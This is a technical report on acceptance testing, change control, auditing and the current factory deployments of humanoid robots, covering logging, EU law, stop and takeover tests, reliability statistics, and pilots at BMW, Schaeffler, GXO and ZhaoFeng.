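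The hash chain should contain the fingerprint of each encrypted recording rather than the recording itself. The plant can then delete a recording without breaking the chain, because the fingerprint remains. The *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose single events, so the officer could open only the two minutes around the drop. The recorder should add a random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could identify a short entry such as a staff code by calculating the fingerprints of all 5,000 codes and finding the match.

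EU law recognises no general ownership of machine data, so it is more useful to ask who can access the data. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected product can obtain the data that its use generates and share them with others. The supplier needs a contract with the user before it may use the non-personal data for its own purposes, such as training the next controller. The plant is the user under the Act. The associate usually is not, though data protection law entitles her to a copy of the data about herself.

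After an incident, investigators may suspect the supplier. If the recordings go straight to the supplier's cloud, the plant depends on the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product. The contract should therefore require a complete copy on the plant's premises, in a documented format, with the tools to read it. It should also forbid either side from deleting any recordings once someone reports an incident. An agreement with the works council can give an injured worker's representative access to the same recordings that the supplier gets, on the same day.

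## Testing before start-up and after every change

The officer who investigated the dropped panel could have found most of the gaps in the record by staging an event and trying to reconstruct it before the robot started work. An acceptance audit does this for the whole cell. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, from an audit, which judges whether the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim.

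An auditor can check a claim such as "Carrying up to 12 kg on a dry floor at up to 0.5 m/s, the robot is seated with its power off within 3.5 seconds of any stop signal", but "The robot stops safely" is too vague. The specific claim covers only the conditions it names, so a good result on a dry floor is not evidence that the robot will stop in time on a wet one.

### Seven steps for one cell

No published standard sets out an acceptance audit for a humanoid cell. An integrator could take these steps in order, keeping everyone outside the fence until the stops have passed their tests.

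| Step | Pass criterion | Sign of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Check the documents and the risk assessment | Every hazard in this cell has a protective measure, and every measure has a test | The assessment describes another floor, panel or software version |
| Trigger every stop from every position | No fall, and a standstill within the time used to place the light curtain, in every trial | The log shows that something else had already stopped the robot |
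| Withdraw permission at random moments | The robot makes only the movements in the exit plan for that phase, within the time limit | The exit and the normal job look the same at the moments tested |
| Cut the network | The robot stops within the watchdog's limit and stays stopped when the connection returns | The testers tried only clean, complete cuts |
| Inject sensor faults | The robot detects each fault in the specified time, and its exit doesn't rely on the failed part | Every fault made a signal disappear |
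| Stage a takeover with the night shift | Someone answers within the time the robot can safely wait, and all conditions for handing back control hold | The crew answers much faster than on ordinary nights |
| Ask someone who was absent to reconstruct one event from the logs | The order of events, the software and the person in charge match the auditor's own video | The account contains a detail that is in no log |

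**Documents.** Ding and colleagues label each number in their timing budget as specified, configured or measured. An auditor can ask the supplier to label its numbers the same way. If the supplier has only specified a stopping time, the next step is to measure it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that users can test the safety functions, and to supply any special equipment and test procedures they need. A plant that tests five stop devices ten times in each of six phases of a task has to stop the robot 300 times. At five minutes per stop, including the reset, this takes 25 hours. Some of the stops have to happen while the robot has one foot in the air.

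An obstacle detector like the one in the Siemens cell can spoil this test by stopping the robot before the tester reaches the light curtain, which makes a broken curtain appear to work. The testers should therefore switch the detector off for the test. They may attach the robot to a slack overhead line to protect it, but they have to count a trial as a fall if the line goes tight.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points, comparing the result with the approved exit plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. Random moments drawn from the whole cycle can miss the short phases. If placing the panel takes 2 seconds of a 48-second cycle, only two or three of 60 random moments are likely to fall in that phase, and there is an 8 per cent chance that none will. Drawing ten random moments within each phase avoids this problem. When the panel is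 half seated, the exit plan is for the robot to finish seating it, which it would have done anyway, so the testers must also check that the welding arms were blocked and that the robot went to its dock.

**Network.** A radio link often fades, delays messages or drops a third of them before it fails completely. The Machinery Regulation covers fluctuations in the connection, its loss and its return, so the testers should create all three. They should also cut the links to the supervision room and the supplier's servers, in case the robot depends on one of them and nobody has noticed.

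**Sensors.** Unplugging a camera usually raises an error at once. A camera that keeps sending its last picture, or that someone has knocked a centimetre to one side, may raise none, so injecting these faults is more instructive. Tests of balance sensor faults should come last, with the robot on its line.

The takeover test should take place at three in the morning, with the normal rota on duty and nobody from the supplier in the building. Staff can know the month of the test but not the night. The auditor then compares their response time with the times in the previous month's log.

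The auditor picks one event from the earlier steps, preferably one with two causes close together, and asks someone who was not there to reconstruct it from the logs. That person is not allowed to phone colleagues or the supplier. If they can't open the files without the supplier's help, the cell fails the test, because the plant would have the same difficulty after an accident.

A plant that repeats a failed test until it passes will eventually accept a bad robot. A robot that falls in 20 per cent of stops has an 11 per cent chance of staying upright through ten stops in a row. If the plant reruns the series after each failure, that robot has about an even chance of passing within six attempts. After a failure, the plant should find the cause and change something before starting the series again, and the report should list every attempt.

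The plant also has to define success before testing. *ReLoco* (2026) studied a learned humanoid controller that gets up after falling. The robot received 47 kicks while standing. It stayed up 5 times, fell and got up 34 times, and went into hardware protection 8 times. Its success rate was 83 per cent if success means ending up on its feet, but 11 per cent if it means staying up, as it would in a factory.

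### Why running hours prove so little

Suppose a robot has worked for 1,250 hours without a dangerous event. If such events happen at random at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate a clean record would be even less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about

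3 / n

For 1,250 hours, the upper bound is 0.0024 dangerous events per hour, so the record is compatible with one every 417 hours, or about every 52 shifts.

A safety function at performance level d must stay below 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, which is 2,400 times lower. Showing this through operation alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot working day and night would need 342 years, and ten robots working two shifts a day would need about 75 years. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

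The number of times the stop was triggered may also be a better measure than the hours. If people triggered it 40 times in those 1,250 hours and it always worked, it could still fail about 7 per cent of the time. The hours don't carry over to a retrained controller either. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes to the model, its data or its surroundings among the reasons evidence goes out of date, and a plant that retrains every month never has more than a month of hours for the current version.

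Running hours still help find frequent faults and nuisance stops, and one fall in the first week refutes a claim that falls are rare. But evidence for a very low failure rate has to come from the architecture. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. One channel alone would fail ten times too often for level d. If an automatic test checks both every day, the chance of two separate failures between tests adds almost nothing to the failure rate. The main remaining risk is a fault that disables both channels at once, for instance in a shared power supply.

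- If such shared faults make up 2 per cent of each channel's failures, the circuit fails 0.0000002 times per hour and is good enough for level d.
- If they make up 20 per cent, it fails 0.000002 times per hour and is not.

Either circuit would almost certainly run for 1,250 hours without a failure, so running them that long wouldn't show which is which, but an engineer can tell from the circuit diagram.

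The failure rate of the Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop is also the sum of its parts' rates. Detection contributes about 0.9 failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0, and the two contactors that cut the power about 1.4. On a balancing humanoid, the balance software and the legs take the place of the contactors. Nobody has a failure rate for them, and no practical amount of running would be enough to measure one.

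### What fault injection and simulation add

Fault injection tests whether the architecture works as designed. The Siemens reference design assumes that its diagnostics detect at least 99 per cent of dangerous failures. If testers inject 300 different faults and the diagnostics detect them all, the 3/n rule puts the share of missed faults below 1 per cent. The test takes days instead of centuries, but the result holds only if the 300 faults are a fair sample of those that occur in practice. A supplier that chooses the faults will tend to pick ones its engineers considered when they designed the diagnostics.

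Engineers can simulate a stop at thousands of moments in the robot's stride, with different loads and floors, to find where to concentrate the real tests. But the simulated robot may differ from the real one. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) warns that success in simulation doesn't fully describe how a robot behaves on hardware.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) offers a way to use simulators without having to trust them. To test the claim that a stop fails at least 20 per cent of the time, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim on each real trial. With a moderate bet, each successful stop multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.2, and each failed one multiplies it by 0.2. Once the wealth reaches 20, the tester can reject the claim at 95 per cent confidence, which takes 17 successful stops in a row.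 The largest possible bet needs only 14, but it loses everything at the first failure.

The tester uses the simulators only to decide how much to bet. A poor simulator wastes real trials but can't make the conclusion invalid, because only real trials change the wealth. The tester may also look at the result after every trial and stop at any time, which would invalidate most ordinary statistical tests. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the method's range of plausible values was about 52 per cent narrower than that of established methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

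That saving matters to a plant that can carry out only 30 falls. But with no failures in n trials, even the boldest bet gives a bound of about 3/n, so a perfect simulator would not make it practical to demonstrate level d.

### Published test methods

Researchers have long tested the balance of legged robots by pushing them by hand, kicking them or throwing balls at them, but these tests can't be repeated exactly. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) instead used a machine from car-safety and helmet research. It uses compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram into the robot at a set speed, repeatable to within 0.1 m/s. They hit Agility's Digit robot 36 times from the front while it walked on the spot under three different controllers, one of them an earlier version of Agility's own. The best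 controller withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about that of an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

The study also found that a harder hit did not always have a worse outcome, because the result depends on how the controller reacts. Surviving the hardest expected push therefore doesn't show that a robot will survive gentler ones, so a plant has to test the whole range, from several sides and with a panel in the robot's hands. The study covered only frontal hits.

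The standards organisation ASTM began drafting a test method for disturbance rejection in legged robots in June 2023. According to ASTM (2023), Weng, who is also the draft's technical contact, wants it to measure accurately whether a legged robot can walk without falling over. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of any standard in the area as the reason for the project. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists the method as a proposal and shows no active standard. A plant can borrow the impactor idea but can't yet ask a supplier for a certificate based on the ASTM method.

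Prather and Keller, writing for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, propose that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. The division is sensible, but a buyer needs all three, because a method for pushing a robot is of limited use until someone decides how hard a push it must withstand.

Other tests measure capability. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) describes walking and handling tasks from the US standards institute NIST, meant to represent the minimum a commercial humanoid should manage. Makers may run the tests themselves, at NIST or at another participating facility. NIST plans to publish combined results, and its agreements with makers can keep their names out, so a buyer may not learn how a particular model did. The article also mentions a benchmark from the German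 research institute Fraunhofer IPA, with six criteria for humanoid safety and development.

In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) suggested that several people audit the learned controller itself by watching recordings of the robot and marking each short stretch as acceptable or not. The robot would then come with a sheet giving the share of acceptable stretches for each task and how much the auditors disagreed. This can catch a robot that delivers the panel correctly but swings it past someone's head on the way. Bharadhwaj stressed that the proposal was not yet a practical framework.

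No outside body appears to have published an audit of a learned controller in a factory humanoid. The closest work is the outside stress test of SPARK's safety filters, which ran entirely in simulation.

### What to repeat after a change

A passed audit applies to one version of the software, one task and one layout. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, recommend that auditors set the criteria for the next audit in their report, either a fixed schedule or an event that triggers it. For the cell, the triggers could look like this:

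| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained learned controller | Exits, sensor faults, takeover, and stops while the hands are near the rack or fixture |
| New balance controller | Everything except the reconstruction |
| New task or heavier panel | Everything |
| Moved rack, fixture or fence | Documents, stops, exits and network |
| Changed speed limit or safety program | Documents and all stops |
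| New shift pattern or supervision team | Takeover |
| New recorder or log format | Reconstruction |

The first row includes stop tests because a retrained controller may hold the arms differently when a stop begins. The network needs testing after a rack is moved because steel can block the radio signal.

Comparing success rates may not reveal that a new version behaves differently. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* compares two controllers on a four-legged robot that climbed and descended stairs 50 times with each. The robot completed 49 runs with the first controller and 50 with the second, but it scuffed its feet 14 times with the first and 7 times with the second. That gap in scuffs could arise by chance about one time in five, so a plant should compare several such measures, including grip position, contact force and distance from the fence.

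A staged release limits the damage if the tests miss something. The new version can start on recorded camera pictures, where engineers compare its targets with those of the old one, then go into simulation, then move scrap panels with one robot. After that, one robot does real work with the new version while the other nine keep the old one. Suppose the old version fails in 1 per cent of cycles and the new one in 2 per cent. In an eight-hour shift of 600 cycles, at 48 seconds each, the old version would fail about 6 times and the new one about 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Over five shifts, or 3,000 cycles, they would fail about 30 and 60 times, a much clearer difference. The plant should therefore wait at least a week before updating the other robots, and longer before judging rarer faults.

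Rolling back means restoring the whole approved set of files, not only the model. Staff should do this with the robots docked, then restart the software and check the fingerprints against the archive. They should also practise it during the acceptance audit. The old version may no longer suit the cell if someone has changed the gripper pads since, so a rollback also needs a short series of test stops and exits.

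The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. An auditor can compare this evidence with the plant's record of approvals. If the robot recorded a change that has no matching approval, someone has bypassed change control.

### When a change makes the plant a manufacturer

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a *substantial modification* only if all of these conditions hold:

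- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- That risk requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

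The last condition excludes many changes. The stability part rarely matters for a fixed arm, but for a legged robot it could cover almost anything that makes a fall more likely. Nobody has settled how authorities will apply the definition to learned controllers, so the answers below are only a plausible reading.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a retrained controller within the limits of its own risk assessment | No | The manufacturer planned the change |
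| The plant retrains the controller on its own takeovers and leaves all limits alone | Usually not | The existing stops and fence still suffice |
| The plant uses a panel heavier than the instructions allow, and the robot now needs a tether | Yes | The change was unplanned and requires a measure for stability |
| The plant opens a second side of the cell and connects another light curtain to the safety controller | Probably | The new device changes the safety control system |
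| The plant raises the walking speed and moves the fence back | Unclear | The risk rises, but the safety control system may stay as it was |

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine or, if the change affects the safety of only one part of an assembly, for that part. They declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. If the change adds a learned system that ensures a safety function, they may also need a notified body.

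When the supplier's engineer installs a model that the plant trained, it can be unclear who "carried out" the change, so the contract should name the responsible party for each kind of change. The plant should also ask which changes the supplier's risk assessment already covers. An authority is unlikely to accept that the manufacturer foresaw a change if the assessment covers "all future software" without analysing any particular change.

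A change that does not meet the definition can still be dangerous. The plant still has its duties as an employer, and the tests in the previous table apply whatever the legal status of the change.

### Who should do the auditing

Supplier, plant and outside body differ in what they can see and what they want.

| Auditor | Access | Interest | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Model, training data, circuit diagrams, internal tests | Wants to sell the robot | Lowest |
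| Plant | Cell, staff and logs, but usually not the inside of the model | Wants the line to run, but also pays for accidents | Medium, lower if the safety officer reports to the production manager |
| Outside body | Whatever the contract grants | Wants to keep its reputation and its client | Highest, provided that the supplier doesn't choose and pay it |

More independent auditors tend to have less access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only try inputs and observe outputs, those who can also inspect the model's internals, and those who see code, documentation and internal test results. An outside body with only the first kind of access can watch the robot stop but can't check whether two channels share a power supply. Benbouzid and colleagues, some of whom worked at Volkswagen, note that third-party audits are costly but earn more trust, while internal ones encourage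 teams to document their work. They piloted their procedure at two organisations. The requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues compiled have wide support among the 128 practitioners they surveyed, but nobody has yet measured whether the requirements improve real audits.

Benbouzid and colleagues also suggest that developers write out their argument for why the system is good enough, so that an auditor can challenge its assumptions, and that auditors add their own tests where the developers' tests seem poorly chosen. For the humanoid, the supplier could write the argument for the architecture and the plant could run the seven steps. The outside body would then examine the supplier's argument, choose which faults to inject, randomly select the moments when permission is withdrawn, and pick the event to be reconstructed. This takes an outsider a few days and removes the easiest ways to rig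 the tests.

The auditors also need someone who will act on a bad result. If their report goes only to a manager whose bonus depends on the start date, a failed takeover at three in the morning can easily end up mentioned only in an appendix. The plant can send the report to the safety officer and the works council on the same day, and require the safety officer's signature before the robot starts.

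## How current factory deployments measure up

Suppliers sold around 7,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* compares that with the roughly 542,000 conventional industrial robots that companies installed in 2024. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of the humanoids did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted training data. Carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

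Other counts are higher. The market research firm Interact Analysis estimates that over 20,000 humanoids were produced in 2025 (Wiley Industry News, *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly*, 2026). Figures from the consultancy Omdia, cited in China Daily (2026), imply about 13,000 shipments, since AgiBot shipped 5,100 robots and had 39 per cent of the market. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots, which probably explains part of the difference. Interact also estimates that only about 10 per cent of the robots went into real applications, mostly small proofs of concept. That is about 2,000 robots across all industries, so a plant has few existing sites to compare its planned cell with.

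Most of the published figures come from the robot makers, though reporters have occasionally asked a customer to confirm a maker's claims.

### Figure at BMW

Figure reports that its Figure 02 robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday at Spartanburg, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. At three parts per cycle, that makes about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time, compared with a target of 84 seconds. The robots may have spent some of the extra time waiting for the line, running tests or standing still after a fault, but the published totals don't separate these.

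If one robot worked at a time, 1,250 hours would fill 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March 2025, a Figure robot practised in the body shop only outside production hours, which accounts for part of the difference. After that it worked during production, but it was still a single robot doing the same limited job. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had claimed that a "fleet" of robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Assembly Magazine later reported that the whole pilot used two robots.

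Figure says it logged every intervention, so it must know how many there were per shift, but it has published only its goal of zero. Its accuracy goal was to place all three panels correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles. A ten-hour shift fits 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could misplace a panel in four of them and still meet that goal. Someone presumably has to deal with those panels before the welding arms start.

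The robot's forearm failed more often than any other part. It contained a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and Figure left the board out of the next model. Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal" but gives no number. For safety, it would also help to know what the hand did with its panel when the wrist stopped receiving messages.

Neither company has described the barriers, how the robot is stopped or the supervisors at the cell. A photo in Salvador's (2026) *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* shows safety fencing behind a Figure 02 at the plant, but not where people stood during production. Torka nevertheless concludes in the BMW press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that humanoids can "safely perform precise, repeatable work steps". The output figures give some support to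 "precise" and "repeatable", but readers can't verify "safely" from what has been published.

In June 2026, BMW announced a different job for the successor, Figure 03. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A tugger train or a transport robot then takes the trolley to the line. This job makes it harder to keep adequate records and to separate people from the robot. A misplaced panel causes trouble at the welding fixture within seconds, but an assembly worker may discover a part in the wrong slot much later, so the plant has to keep the robot's recordings at least until then. Full trolleys also have to leave the robot's work area. If a light curtain stops the robot for every trolley, the plant loses output, and if the curtain ignores trolleys, it may miss a person walking beside one.

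### Digit at Schaeffler and GXO

Agility's Digit has worked at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, in daily eight-hour shifts, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. New Market Pitch sells market research, so its numbers are secondhand. The Wall Street Journal reported that Digit carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt in about a minute. It also reported that neither company disclosed how many robots were there. At the time, Digit could not detect people nearby and worked behind a Plexiglas barrier. In mid-2026, Mint still described Agility's robots as working in a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

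GXO uses Digit in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. New Market Pitch reports that the robots have moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic boxes) there since June 2024. Over two years of weekdays, that is about 200 totes a day, though the count may be older than the article. At one minute per tote, a single robot could move 200 in under three and a half hours. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, so a lack of suitable work or robot downtime probably limited the daily total.

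Agility says its deployed humanoids all work behind barriers. Its written testimony to a US Senate committee describes its robots as handling materials "alongside human coworkers", and NVIDIA describes the robots at GXO as working "alongside human crews". "Alongside" here can only mean on the other side of a barrier, so a buyer who visits one of these sites should check where the barrier is and who goes through it.

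Agility has published more than Figure about how its robot stops, but it describes the product rather than individual installations, and it is unclear which version runs at which site. The Wall Street Journal reported that the worker who used to carry the baskets at Cheraw had moved up to a supervisory position, but it is unclear whether that worker now watches Digit.

### Fifteen robots at a bearing maker

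Leju Robotics has one of the larger deployments, with 15 of its Kuavo humanoids adapted to 15 workstations at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. The robots handle more than ten kinds of parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that after a year they had run for about 1,000 hours, completed over 60,000 parts and kept their success rate above 98 per cent. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

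Loading 60,000 parts at 37.5 seconds each takes 625 hours, so the 1,000 hours are almost certainly a total for all the robots. Each one would then have run for about 67 hours in a year, a little over eight shifts. That looks more like a long trial than regular production, even with fifteen robots at fifteen workstations.

The success rate also affects staffing. If all 15 robots worked at once, they would load 1,440 parts an hour, as many as six skilled workers. A 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 29 failures an hour. If each took a person three minutes to fix, that would create about 86 minutes of work every hour, enough for two people. Robots that notice a failed grip and try again would need less help, so a plant should ask whether the 98 per cent success rate includes second attempts.

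At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 training grasps. They then needed further rounds of data to handle oil stains, changing light and people moving around, so the 1,000 hours probably cover several versions of the controller. The mention of people moving around suggests that staff came within view of the robots' cameras. If so, ZhaoFeng would be a more interesting site for studying shared work than the fenced American ones.

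City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years. For now, supervisors mostly have to judge whether a robot has picked up the right part and put it in the right place.

### Trials at other companies and the planned fleets

In March 2025, Hyundai showed Boston Dynamics' Atlas preparing components for the assembly line in a parts warehouse, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Hyundai has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots for longer. At its Singapore plant, which opened in 2023, they followed human workers and recorded the workers' results, and software raised an alarm when something differed from the reference. A plant could check a humanoid the same way, by comparing every panel it places with a picture of a correctly placed one.

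Two German carmakers are also testing humanoids in Europe. Since late 2025, BMW has been testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, in the assembly of high-voltage batteries and components in Leipzig. Mercedes-Benz has tested Apptronik's Apollo, which comes with legs or wheels, in Germany and Hungary.

Several companies now plan fleets far larger than any of these:

- GXO and Apptronik aim for up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).
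- The British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants by 2032, as Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports.
- UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 that is meant to build over 10,000 robots a year, on legs and on wheels, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). In 2025 it shipped about 1,000.
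- Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California. Elon Musk said that customers could receive robots in 2027, as Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports.

China's government also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids at the scale of 10,000 units, Xinhua reports.

Supervision would have to grow with these fleets. If each of 1,000 robots called for help once an hour and each call took three minutes, the calls would keep 50 operators constantly busy. GXO would need perhaps twice as many on every shift to keep waiting times tolerable. Because GXO will pay for the robots as a service, its contract with Apptronik should specify which company employs the operators.

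If Tesla used Optimus in its own plants, it would be the robot's maker, the integrator and the employer. There would be no customer to give a second account, as BMW's spokesperson did about Figure.

Samsung may go further. Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that it wants to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen. These agents can watch more robots than a person can, but they cannot be responsible for them. In an EU plant, the Machinery Regulation would still require a supervisor for autonomous mobile robots, and Samsung would have to name one.

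### The sites against the requirements

The table compares the three installations with the most published detail. "Not disclosed" means no public account by the maker, the customer or a reporter appears to contain the information. Brackets show who provided each fact.

| Requirement | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at Schaeffler and GXO | Kuavo at ZhaoFeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation: people stay out of reach of an arm or a fall | Fencing visible in a photo (reporter) | Barriers at every site (maker); Plexiglas at Schaeffler (reporters) | Unclear; people move nearby (reporter) |
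| Stop: robot and load reach a state that can last | Not disclosed | Slows down before the power cut (maker, about the product) | Not disclosed |
| Takeover: a trained person can take control and hand it back | Not disclosed | Control pendant (maker, about the product) | Not disclosed |
| Interventions per shift | Goal of zero (maker); result not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Supervision: named people with written rights | Not disclosed | A former basket carrier became a supervisor at Schaeffler (reporters); rights not disclosed | Not disclosed |
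| Records: an outsider can reconstruct an event | Every intervention logged (maker); log not public | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A site marked "not disclosed" may still have the arrangement. BMW and Schaeffler have safety departments and long experience with robots, and plants rarely publish risk assessments even for conventional welding cells. But an outsider can guess much of what a conventional cell contains because it follows ISO 10218, whereas no such standard exists for balancing humanoids.

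A buyer can often get more information than the public can. Before signing, it could ask the supplier for an existing site's intervention log under a confidentiality agreement. It could also ask that site's safety officer, without the supplier present, how staff enter the cell when the robot is stuck.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

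According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel also alleges that he warned Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He says a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. He also says Figure presented the safety roadmap he prepared to two prospective investors, then "gutted" it in the month the company closed a large funding round.

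Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. As of December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported a ruling, a settlement or a trial date, so the allegations appear to be untested in court.

A verdict may not settle how dangerous the robots are. According to the law firm DDG, the claims seek to establish that Figure dismissed Gruendel because of his protected disclosures. He could win by showing that Figure dismissed him for raising reasonable concerns, even if the robots later turned out to be safe. If Figure had another reason to dismiss him, he could lose even if the robots were dangerous.

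Other evidence could settle the technical questions. Measured contact forces would show whether an arm can break a skull, and a recording of the malfunction would show what the robot did to the refrigerator. Dated versions of the safety roadmap would show what Figure removed and when. A plant buying robots from any supplier could ask for the same three things, since it needs to know whether the safety plan it saw before signing still applies.

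### Injuries and near misses

In mid-2026, humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injury. Shortly before, there had been two mishaps in public: a humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. Neither happened in a factory, but a fence would have kept the child out of reach of the robot's leg.

The Unitree H1 that lost control during testing in July 2025 damaged equipment. The alleged gash in the refrigerator door would be another near miss if a court confirmed it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, already lists the lawsuit in its AI incident monitor as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). Software wrote that entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. Anyone who counts incidents by counting entries in such databases would include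 an allegation that has not been confirmed in court.

The makers' statement covers only the period up to mid-2026, before many of the robots now in use were shipped, and it depends on what customers tell the makers. In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. They don't have to report a robot that falls over in an empty cell, or one that knocks a technician's arm without injuring it badly. Such events are the best early warning of serious injuries, but most are recorded only in the plant's own files, if at all.

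### Prudence or missing evidence

The fences and the small numbers of robots may be signs that these companies have been careful. BMW had a robot practise for months outside production hours before using it in production. Agility kept Digit behind barriers while it developed a version meant for shared work. GXO's plan for 1,000 robots depends on successful trials. With one or two robots in a plant, a bad software update does little damage and somebody can watch each machine closely.

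The same facts could also mean that nobody has tested the supervision of shared work. If a technician had entered the cell twice for five minutes in each of Figure's 125 shifts, a person and a robot would have been together for about 21 of the 1,250 running hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the record would be compatible with one dangerous event in every seven hours of shared presence. The real exposure at Spartanburg may have been higher or lower, but in any fenced cell it is much smaller than the running hours suggest.

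Small pilots also hide the staffing problems. With only one robot, calls for help can't queue up and several robots can't fail at once, so a site can run well for a year without anyone finding out how many robots one technician can look after.

The fences were probably the right decision, but they leave the second problem unsolved. That problem is becoming more urgent because the companies' growth depends on removing the fences. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, calls safe cooperation with people "the critical unlock for scaled humanoid adoption", as quoted in The Robot Report. In 2026 Agility announced plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion, which gives it a reason to achieve this quickly. The International Federation of Robotics says humanoids must also match industrial requirements for cycle times, and a robot that stops whenever someone comes near will struggle to do that.

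Fenced sites could already supply some of the missing evidence. People enter these cells to clear jams, replace forearms and reset stops, which is the closest thing to shared work that exists today. Without revealing how the learned controller works, a company could publish how often staff went in, whether the robot was standing, sitting or switched off at the time, and who allowed it to restart.

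Schaeffler has the next good opportunity to compare how often legged and wheeled robots need a person. Between December 2026 and June 2027, Humanoid's robots are due to start moving boxes in Herzogenaurach and to take part in a test close to full-scale operation in Schweinfurt. They will probably be on wheels, since Humanoid's supply agreement with Schaeffler covers joints for its wheeled models. Schaeffler would then have wheeled robots in Germany and legged ones in a cage in South Carolina, both moving containers. The Machinery Regulation begins to apply during the same period, so the two German sites may end up with robots under both the old and the new rules.
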